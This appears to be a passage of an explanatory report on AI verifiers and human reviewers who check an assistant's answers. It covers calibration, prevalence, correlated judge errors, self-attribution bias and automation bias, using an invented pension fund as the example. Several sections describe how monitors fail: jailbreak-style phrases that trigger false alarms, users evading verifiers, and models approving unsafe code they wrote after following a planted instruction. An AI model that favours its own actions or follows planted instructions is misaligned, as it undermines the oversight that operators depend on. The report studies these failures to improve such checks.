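If T is above 1, every probability moves closer to 0.5. For example, if the raw scores differ by 4, the verifier reports a probability of 0.98 without scaling and 0.67 with T = 5.7, the best value for Mistral-7B. Hu chose the T that made the correct labels most probable on half of the items, then tested it on the other half. The best values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For Mistral, it fell from 0.198 to 0.035.

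Temperature scaling does not make the verdicts any better. It keeps all the scores in the same order and leaves each one on the same side of 0.5, so a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 makes exactly the same mistakes as before. It does affect other thresholds. With the invented fund's two thresholds, 0.2 and 0.9, scaling would send the answer in the example to a reviewer instead of blocking it. The fund should therefore scale the scores first and choose its thresholds afterwards. (Hu also tested how much it helps to send the least confident verdicts to people, and the benefit varied widely between models.)

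A verifier can have low calibration error and still be inaccurate. OLMo had one of the lowest calibration errors, 0.127, but missed more than half of the harmful items.

Calibration also depends on prevalence. Half of the items in Hu's collection are harmful, and if a verifier is well calibrated on that mix, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the item breaks the requirement. In the invented fund, acceptable answers outnumber violations by 99 to 1. If scores for violating and acceptable answers are distributed as they were in the benchmark, the odds fall to 9 to 99, so only about 8% of the answers that score 0.9 would be violations. To fix this, the fund could calibrate the verifier on a labelled sample of its own answers or correct the odds for the real prevalence.

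### Swapping the answer letters

In Hu's prompt, the models chose A to flag an item and B to pass it. Hu then swapped the letters for four models on three of the benchmarks. In four of the twelve combinations, the swap reversed which type of error was more common. OLMo's results on the moral judgements changed most. With the original letters, it flagged 3% of acceptable items and missed 80% of unacceptable ones, but after the swap it flagged 73% and missed 2%.

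Llama still produced more false alarms than misses, but reversing the order in the prompt cut its false-alarm rate on one benchmark from 97% to 33%. Rewording the instruction instead cut it to 49%. Llama's poor overall result is therefore partly due to the prompt. An operator would be sensible to try both orders on labelled examples before blaming or trusting a model, and then to keep the prompt fixed.

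### Frontier models as verifiers

Larger and newer models' errors are less lopsided than those of Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo, but still common. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), GPT, Grok and Gemini models judged answers that the same three models had written from retrieved documents. Some answers had adopted a false claim that the researchers had planted. The judges missed 9% to 22% of these answers, depending on the pairing of writer and judge, and 78% to 94% of their flags were correct.

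The judges missed 15% of answers that only repeated the planted false claim, and 33% of those that gave both the false claim and the true one. Most of the apparent false alarms, 176 of 209, concerned answers that pointed out a conflict or declined to answer. The invented fund would meet such cases whenever two of its documents disagree. Its criteria should state whether an answer like "one document gives 25% and another 30%" passes or gets flagged, because even strong models seem to have trouble deciding.

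The same model can also be too strict on one requirement and too lenient on another. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on public comments from news sites. It caught 91% of violations for offensive wording, but only 57% of all its verdicts on wording were correct, because it also flagged a lot of mild language. It caught only 25% of violations for harmful intent, yet 92% of its verdicts on intent were correct, because it passed the many comments that had no harmful intent. An operator who tested the model on only one of these requirements would misjudge how it handles the other.

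Models from different companies can disagree about the same replies. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three models and a psychologist scored chatbots' replies to people in distress. Gemini was the most lenient. It scored the handling of crises 1.89 points higher than the psychologist did, and gave the top score of 5 to a reply that underreacted to a risk of self-harm. Claude tended to see crises where there were none, and GPT-5 fell between the two. On empathy, the models differed most from the psychologist over warm but empty replies, which they scored 4 or 5 and the psychologist scored 1 or 2. The models' instructions capped such replies at 3. If a threshold on these scores were used to flag replies, Gemini's leniency would lead to misses and Claude's caution to false alarms.

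### Harmless requests in alarming words

Many false alarms come from wording that only resembles an attack. In *Omni-UBench* (October 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this on models that accept text, images, sound and video. They took phrases common in attempts to get around a model's safeguards, such as an instruction to list the steps for the activity shown in the picture, and combined them with harmless images, recordings and videos from ordinary test sets. The resulting combinations were all harmless, so any flag was a false alarm.

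| Model | Images: ordinary question | Images: suspicious phrase | Video: ordinary question | Video: suspicious phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 37% | 14% | 59% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 1% | 25% | 2% | 13% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 21% | 74% | 47% | 29% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 3% | 3% | 5% | 8% |

The columns for ordinary questions show how often each model flagged the original test items. Gemini's false-alarm rate on images rose from 2% to 37% even though the images came from the same source, so the phrases probably account for most of the increase. The phrases hardly affected OmniGuard, but it also missed many real violations. It caught only 35% of the attacks in one set that hides harmful requests in images, and none in a set of encoded text. A verifier unaffected by suspicious phrases may have learned to judge the content, or it may just rarely flag anything.

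Wang and colleagues then replaced harmful inputs with blank images, silence or a repeated filler word, which left nothing to flag. MultiGuard, a small guard model, still flagged 90% of the masked texts, and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged all of them. Gemini and MiMo flagged none of the masked inputs. An operator could run a test like this on any verifier at almost no cost. The invented fund might submit a few hundred answers of meaningless filler and count the flags.

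Training a model to catch more violations can make this problem worse. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni-30B as a guard, its score for catching attacks rose by 21 points out of 100, but its average score on the two harmless test sets fell by 12. For MiniCPM-o-4.5, the first score rose by 48 points and the second fell by 31. The tests cover users' requests, not assistants' answers, but answers often repeat the user's words. If a member asks how to "kill off" an old pension plan, a verifier that reacts to the phrase could flag a good answer about transferring it.

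### What a flag is worth when violations are rare

The best-balanced guard model in Hu's comparison, WildGuard, raised false alarms on 13.1% of acceptable items and missed 10.9% of harmful ones. If the invented fund had a verifier with the same rates, one day would look like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violations** | 891 | 109 | 1,000 |
| **Acceptable answers** | 12,969 | 86,031 | 99,000 |
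| **Total** | 13,860 | 86,140 | 100,000 |

Only 891 of the 13,860 flags, about 6%, would be correct. In Hu's balanced collection, the same rates make about 87% of flags correct.

These numbers also show when a verifier is worth running at all. Hu weighs the two errors with a cost formula:

cost per output = (1 − v) × a + v × λ × m

Here v is the prevalence, a is the false-alarm rate, m is the miss rate, and λ is the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one miss. According to Hu, OLMo's errors do the least total harm of any compared model's when harmful content makes up 5% or less of the total, even though it misses more than half of that content. But the comparison leaves out the option of passing everything, whose average harm per output, measured in false alarms, is v × λ. A verifier does less harm than that only if λ is greater than the number of false alarms it raises for each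 violation it catches. For the invented fund, that number is 12,969 / 891, or about 15. Blocking 15 good answers is probably worthwhile if it stops one disclosure of a member's data, but it isn't worthwhile if it only stops one remark about mortgages. At 1% prevalence, OLMo would raise about 21 false alarms for each violation it caught.

The fund can't assume that benchmark error rates will hold in its service. Its requirements differ from WildGuard's list of harms, and most of its acceptable answers are easier to judge than the items researchers selected to test a model. Its violations may be harder to spot, and the rates of false alarms and misses can both change over time. People who try to evade a verifier can also raise its miss rate far above the measured one.

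Results on ordinary content suggest how far off the benchmark rates can be. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts with 1,000 that Bluesky's own moderation had already labelled. Human annotators judged 2.7% of the random posts and 83.7% of the labelled posts unsafe.

| Model | Correct flags, random posts | Correct flags, labelled posts | Missed, random posts | Missed, labelled posts |
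|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 88% | 33% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 87% | 42% | 2% |

The share of correct flags is lower, as expected when unsafe posts are rare. The published figures imply that Gemini flagged about 1.5% of the safe random posts and GPT-5.6 about 3.6%, much less than WildGuard's 13.1%. No model flagged any of another 1,000 posts from news media, universities and similar organisations. Ordinary acceptable content is evidently easier to judge than benchmark items, which is good news for the invented fund.

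Gemini missed 3% of the unsafe posts that Bluesky had already labelled, but 33% of those in the random sample. Violations that a platform has already caught are probably the obvious ones, so a test set built from past flags would make a verifier look better than it is. The random sample had only 27 unsafe posts, so Gemini's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 52%. The posts also came from people, not an AI system. At Gemini's rates on the random sample, about 30% of the fund's flags would be correct, but a third of its violations would be missed.

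In the same experiment, models that received only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories flagged far too many posts. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions was an easy way to reduce these false alarms. It roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

### What a pass is worth

Users see the answers that pass, so the share of violations among those answers matters more to them than the verifier's accuracy. It follows directly from the two error rates. Out of all outputs, a share v × m breaks the requirement and passes, while a share (1 − v) × (1 − a) is acceptable and passes. The share of violations among the passed answers is therefore:

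vm / (vm + (1 − v)(1 − a))

The table applies this formula to a verifier that misses 20% of violations and flags 5% of acceptable answers.

| Violations before the check | Violations among passed answers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 1.1% |
| 19.2% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 17.4% |
| 90% | 65.5% |

A pass is therefore much weaker evidence when the assistant is often wrong. The row for 19.2% is realistic for some uses. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public ranking by the company Vectara, in which the newest models from four leading developers added unsupported claims to between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries, even though they had the source document. If 6.5% of summaries contained unsupported claims, about 1.4% of the summaries this verifier passed would still contain them.

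An average error rate can hide much higher rates on some questions. If 1% of the invented fund's answers are wrong overall, the rate might be 0.5% on most questions and 50% on the hardest 1%, such as those about pension rights after a divorce. Answers to the hard questions would then be wrong 17.4% of the time even after the verifier passed them, although the verifier looks excellent on the day's totals.

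This is why it is risky to let an assistant retry until an answer passes. Suppose that 100 members ask questions on which the assistant is wrong half the time. If the guardrail blocks flagged answers, about 47 members receive a correct answer, 10 receive a wrong one, and the other 43 or so receive none. If the assistant instead retries until an answer passes, everyone receives an answer, but the number who receive a wrong one rises to 17, while the number who receive a correct one rises to about 83. On questions that the assistant gets wrong nine times out of ten, about two thirds of the answers that pass after retrying are wrong.

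The calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to be wrong. Feedback from the verifier could improve the next attempt, especially if it supplies the missing passage. But it could also lead the assistant to rephrase the same mistake until the verifier no longer flags it. For questions with a poor record, it seems safer to allow only a few retries and then escalate.

### When two verifiers make the same mistake

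An operator might hope to catch the remaining violations by adding a second verifier and blocking an answer if either flags it. If each has a miss rate m and their misses have a correlation ρ, the share of violations that both miss is:

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

A correlation of 0 means the verifiers fail independently, and 1 means they always fail together. The next table shows two verifiers that each miss 20% of violations and flag 5% of acceptable answers. It assumes false alarms are as strongly correlated as misses are.

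| Correlation | Violations both miss | Acceptable answers at least one flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 9.8% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |

Of the hypothetical fund's 1,000 daily violations, 40 would get past both verifiers if their errors were independent, and 120 would if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In one test, two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

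Three studies from 2026 measured the same thing for judge models and converted the average correlation into a number of independent judges:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, which is the core of a claim-by-claim check. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for products in online shops.

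| Source | Judges | Average correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three frontier models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a second dataset, about which response is safer, their accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Agreement between such models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost every time they agreed. People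 disagree about many of Kohli's items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable interpretations. But a judge used by the invented fund would also have to assess ambiguous sentences.

These correlations don't separate false alarms from misses, and none of the three studies used a flag-or-pass check on a live assistant. The results therefore support the general point more strongly than they support any exact figure for the fund.

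It isn't clear how much using verifiers from different companies helps. *SynthAVE* found that errors were less correlated between model families (0.34) than within them (0.53). Hossain and colleagues found similar correlations among frontier models from different companies (0.42) and among Google's own (0.40). In their tests, combining large models with small ones did reduce shared errors, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups, but the small models were much less accurate. On the first dataset, a majority vote of the three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven. On the second, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

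Results also differ on whether a panel beats its best member. *SynthAVE*'s panel did, while Kohli's was no better than its best judge on one dataset and clearly worse on two others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote can't identify which one. An operator also needs labelled examples to find out which model is best, but once they have them, testing each model and choosing the best is cheaper than running a panel.

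In the Colombian study, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. An assistant and its verifier can also make the same mistake, and the verifier will then miss more of the assistant's real mistakes than its benchmark score suggests. For the invented fund, two kinds of check that use different information would probably work better together than two large models with the same prompt. For example, a program that compares the lump-sum limit with the rulebook does not rely on a language model's assumptions about pensions.

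### Do models favour their own output?

Besides sharing mistakes with the assistant, a verifier might be too lenient when it rates text it wrote itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the safety or correctness of code changes and other actions. The action appeared either in a new conversation, as text from the user, or as something the model had just done. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own.

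Models' bias toward their own actions was strongest when those actions were bad, which is when it does the most harm. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, it gave working code a higher rating than faulty code in 99% of comparisons. This fell to 92% when it rated the code in its next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. In one experiment, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code that they had written after following a planted instruction. More reasoning did not reliably reduce this bias.

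The bias depended on where the text appeared in the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the text made little difference by itself. The invented fund should therefore send each answer to its verifier in a new conversation, even if the verifier and the assistant run on the same model. It should also test the verifier on answers that its own assistant has written. The bias was weak or absent when models rated other models' work, so a test with ready-made examples could miss it.

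Earlier research probably exaggerated a related bias, in which a judge prefers its own answer to another model's. A judge that got a question wrong often can't tell which answer is right, so it may choose its own by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose that answer about as often as its own, there was no favouritism. This uncertainty explained about 90% of the preference that earlier experiments had measured, and only about half of the findings remained statistically significant. Some bias remained after the correction. In one test, Gemma-2-9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 23 percentage points, down from an apparent 44. Most of the models in the study are several generations old.

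Results with newer models are mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for its frontier judges to favour their own model family, although the results were less stable when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. In *aipsy-judge*, Gemini favoured its own replies by almost one point. But in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, the Gemini judge caught 90.6% of the errors planted in Gemini's answers, more than the GPT (83.2%) or Grok (85.8%) judges.

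## How well do people check AI outputs, and how do they compare with models?

Language models often make the same mistakes as one another, so an operator who wants an independent check may turn to people. People also make mistakes, and how many depends heavily on their working conditions. Professional reviewers in one study found 97% of violations, while testers in the Anthropic test described earlier, who were busy with other work, stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands inserted into that work.

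### How accurate are people working alone?

The 97% comes from *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025). Reviewers for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable content, watched up to a minute of each of 1,500 social media videos. They looked for drugs, alcohol or tobacco in 500 of them, for death, injury or military conflict in another 500, and for children's content in the rest. About 98% of their flags were correct.

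The reviewers' own verdicts counted as correct unless a senior colleague, who checked a large sample, overruled them. The score therefore measures how often a colleague at the same firm upheld a verdict. If everyone at the firm misread the policy in the same way, the mistake would count as correct. In Anthropic's test, by contrast, the right answer was known because the researchers had planted the dangerous commands.

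The working conditions also differed. Zefr's reviewers only had to look for violations, and more than half of the videos contained one. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a programming task. They each saw a single dangerous command and could approve it with a click.

### Agreement between reviewers

Often nobody knows the right answer, so an operator can only measure how often two reviewers agree. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading when violations are rare. Two reviewers who each flagged 1% of outputs at random would agree on about 98% of all outputs.

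Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts on which the two reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two reviewers in the invented pension fund read the same 100 answers:

| | Reviewer B flags | Reviewer B passes | Total |
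|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A flags** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Reviewer A passes** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 answers and agree on 90, their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. By chance, both would flag 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the answers and both would pass 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. If each reviewer had flagged half of the answers and they had still agreed on 90, p_e would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. Kappa values are thus hard to compare across collections with different shares of violations.

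*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes automated tests for an application built on a language model. Two people and a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, examined the same 60 test cases without seeing the system's verdicts. The judge agreed with one person on 80.0% of cases and with the other on 73.3%. The kappas were further apart, at 0.444 and 0.149, which are usually labelled "moderate" and "slight" agreement.

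The published figures also imply that the judge flagged 16 cases, one person flagged 12 and the other flagged 6. The kappa between the two people could therefore have been at most 0.62, even if the stricter person had flagged all six of the other's cases. The system's own verdicts agreed with the more lenient person's in 63.3% of cases, but the kappa between them was exactly 0. These numbers can't be used to tell who was right, because nobody settled the disputed cases. Similarly, a vendor's report that its verifier agrees with people 80% of the time doesn't establish how often the verifier is right.

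### Carelessness or a different reading of the rule?

Reviewers may disagree because one of them missed something or because they interpret the requirement differently. A reviewer in the invented fund who misses that an answer gives 55 where the rulebook gives 57 has made a mistake that she would admit at once. If she approves "Many members in your position wait until 65" and her colleague flags it, they probably disagree about what counts as advice.

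Showing a reviewer the same answer again some weeks later helps distinguish careless verdicts, which often change, from considered ones, which usually don't. Asking reviewers for their reasons also helps. Another common method is to mix in questions with obvious answers, but the answers need to be more obvious than people tend to assume.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired online workers to label quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines. The workers chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family, and agreement among them was low to medium, depending on the theme. To test whether the workers understood the task, the researchers mixed in questions on which 13 or 14 out of 15 earlier workers had agreed. The workers failed 11.6% of these checks, which is about what ordinary disagreement would produce,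 since 1 or 2 of the 15 earlier workers (7% to 13%) had also given the minority answer.

Adding reviewers reduces careless errors, because people seldom overlook the same thing. It helps much less when reviewers disagree over values. On slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed, for example, a majority vote shows only which view is more common among the reviewers the operator happened to hire.

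### Why people miss rare violations

People miss a larger share of violations when violations are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. Three specialists in blood diseases had provided the correct answers.

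In both experiments, as cancerous cells became more common, the students missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them.

This is partly reasonable. The researchers told the students the proportion in advance, and if 90% of cells are healthy, an unclear image probably shows a healthy one, so guessing "healthy" produces the fewest errors overall. But it is a bad habit when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with a disclosure of another member's data.

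Tiredness may have contributed too. The students in the 10% group judged two blocks of 80 images in which half the cells were cancerous, then twelve blocks in which few were, so the rare cells always came late in the session. But tiredness can't explain the whole effect, because another group worked just as long on mostly cancerous images and missed fewer.

Taking a majority vote made results slightly worse at 10%, though it reduced errors at less extreme proportions. Voting makes whichever verdict is more likely even more likely. If seven people each independently miss 30% of violations, a majority of them will miss only about 13%, but if each misses 51.1%, the majority will miss about 52%.

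Changing the practice material helped more. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images and receive feedback on some of them. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images without feedback. People missed fewer of them when half of the images with feedback were cancerous than when only 20% were. It also helped to ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, because the researchers could then correct the answers with this formula:

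ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

p is the probability a person or group gives, p′ is the corrected probability, and a and b are estimated from images with known answers. Temperature scaling, which corrects models' probabilities, uses only the multiplier a. The added constant b moves every probability in the same direction, so it can change verdicts as well as confidence. With a = 1 and b = 1, a reviewer's 0.30 becomes 0.54, which turns a pass into a flag.

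These people were judging images, not text, and the 51.1% comes from students. The prevalence effect may still apply to reviewers at the invented fund, where only 1% of answers break a requirement. A reviewer who read one answer a minute for eight hours would see 480 answers and about five violations. If she read only answers that the fund's verifier had passed, about 0.1% of which are violations, she would see one roughly every two days. A colleague who read only the flagged answers would find that 31% were real violations, so the prevalence effect should affect him much less.

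### Fluent text and limited attention

Language models make errors that are hard to notice because they are worded as smoothly as correct answers. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people and models tried to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones. The researchers knew where each review came from, so the right answers were certain. Neither group could reliably tell the reviews apart. Both tended to call reviews real, but the models did so more strongly, so the people did better.

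The result suggests that readers can't rely on a false answer sounding false, although detecting a machine's style is a different task from detecting a false claim. A reviewer has to look up the lump-sum limit to find that the invented assistant got it wrong. A reviewer with one minute to check an answer containing five claims has about twelve seconds per claim, including the time to find the right page of the rulebook. With so little time, many reviewers will probably judge the answer by whether it sounds right.

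Older research on aviation, medicine and the military supports this expectation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which traced both complacency and the uncritical acceptance of machine advice to how people divide their limited attention. A person with several tasks looks least closely at the one that seems to be going well without them.

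### The strain of harmful material

Levi and colleagues cite research documenting that repeated exposure to violent or sexual content harms moderators' well-being, and they see this as one reason to automate more of the work.

However, automation can make reviewers see violations more often. In the invented fund, a person reading one answer a minute would see less than one violation an hour in a random sample, but about 19 an hour among flagged answers. This hardly matters for pension questions, but where the violations are threats or descriptions of abuse, the same filter that makes reviewers more alert also makes their work much more distressing.

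### People and models on the same items

Levi and colleagues gave six models the same 1,500 videos, along with the text and transcripts. Each model answered yes-or-no policy questions about each video, such as whether it featured alcohol.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
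| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

The human reviewers were the most accurate overall, although Gemini 2.0 Flash found slightly more violations at about a seventeenth of the cost. But the published figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 23% of acceptable videos, compared with about 2% for the human reviewers.

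Many of the models' mistakes came from single words. Every model flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two mistook a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer" for one about drugs. The models also did worse in languages other than English. In at least one case, though, all six models correctly flagged a video that a human reviewer passed. It was about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, and the senior colleague later corrected the reviewer's verdict.

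These comparisons probably favour people, because the reviewers' own verdicts were the standard. The models also received no training or examples for the task, and all six are at least a generation old. The cost comparison, however, somewhat favours the models. The human figure is review time multiplied by hourly pay, while the models' figure covers only computing, not the time of the staff who turned the policy into questions.

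People and models also overlook different things in text. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), a model flagged a friendly-looking comment that ended in "88", a Nazi reference that a human rater had apparently missed. The same model missed "Cull these knickers", a likely slur disguised by a change of letters, and a short remark about "80 million dead people" that alluded to false claims about an election. Models have the broad knowledge needed to recognise "88", but the other two comments depend on how people talk at a particular time, which human raters may pick up sooner.

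In Anthropic's test, the classifier did far better than the people, the opposite of the result in the test with videos. So neither people nor models are better verifiers in general. People did best when reviewing was their whole job, violations were common and they had a settled policy to follow.

### When the machine's verdict comes first

A reviewer who sees a verifier's flag or pass before reading the answer is no longer an independent check. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict too readily, can lead people to follow wrong advice (commission) or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it (omission), according to earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). People also make the opposite mistake and stop using a system that would have helped them, often after many false alarms.

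According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
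|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was correct, radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group was then wrong more often than right. The experiment can't show how often radiologists follow a real product, because its suggestions were wrong in 30% of cases and few hospitals would keep a system with that error rate. Radiologists might follow a more reliable system even more closely, because they would have fewer reasons to doubt it.

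The same thing happens with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

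Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. For the main diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, and the second group received flawed recommendations on three of them. If that group did as well as the first on the other three, it scored only about 62% on the cases with flawed recommendations.

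All the participants had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically, so training alone is not a sufficient safeguard. Because every group had access to some advice, the trial shows that physicians did worse with bad recommendations than with good ones, but not that they would have done better without any.

### Agreement that the model created

Schroeder and colleagues measured how much a model's suggestions can change a whole group's labels. Some workers labeled the New York quotes without seeing GPT-4's labels, and their majority vote included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had assigned. Other workers saw GPT-4's labels first and could accept or reject each one.

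| Workers who had to agree | GPT-4's labels confirmed, not shown first | GPT-4's labels confirmed, shown first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover different ways of presenting the labels, with and without a notice that they came from an AI. Some of the increase may be legitimate, because people choosing among 20 themes overlook some that apply, and a suggestion can remind them. But the change was large enough to alter conclusions. People found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 quotes when they worked alone, and in 19 when they saw GPT-4's labels.

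The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better than it was. Its average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. If staff in the invented fund labelled test answers with the verifier's verdict on the screen, they would inflate the verifier's measured accuracy in the same way. The kappa between reviewers would probably rise too, because they would all lean towards the same verdict.

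The suggestions also did not save time. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may account for the difference. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, so an operator who relied on reviewers' impressions would conclude that the suggestions had improved their work.

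These were online workers doing a subjective task. Experts might resist more, although the radiologists and physicians didn't resist very much.

### Do explanations help?

*Trusting the Tool* summarises mixed evidence on showing reviewers why the machine reached its verdict. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

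This suggests judging explanations in the invented fund by whether a reviewer can check them. She can confirm a verdict in seconds if the explanation is "The lump-sum claim is unsupported: the rulebook gives 25%", with a link to the paragraph. An explanation such as "The answer appears consistent with the fund's policies" gives her nothing to check and may only reassure her.

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's verdict also reduces over-reliance, according to the same summary. The fund could hide the verifier's verdict until the reviewer has entered her own. This takes longer than confirming a displayed verdict, but any disagreement is then informative because the reviewer made her judgment without seeing the verifier's.

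### Are people and models better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of the standard deviation. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

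On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). An operator who cared only about performance and knew which was better would, on average, have done better using it alone.

The effect of combining people with an AI system depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the system did, adding people made the results worse than the system's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment, in which the interface and the system's accuracy were the same for both tasks.

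| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detect fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

It seems that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the system, and that people who are bad at it overrule the system at the wrong times. This fits the radiologists' results, in which experience helped most when the system's suggestion was wrong.

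The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed a performance loss on decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27) and a gain that was not statistically significant on creating something, such as a text (g = 0.19). A reviewer who chooses between flag and pass is deciding between fixed options, while one who corrects a flagged answer before it goes to the member is doing something closer to creating. Adding explanations or the system's confidence made no significant difference on average, possibly because they help in some settings and harm in others.

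The results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any single workplace. The experiments also predate most current models. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's advice. Only three experiments gave people and machines separate parts of the task from the start. Their average was positive (g = 0.22), but three is far too few for a firm conclusion.

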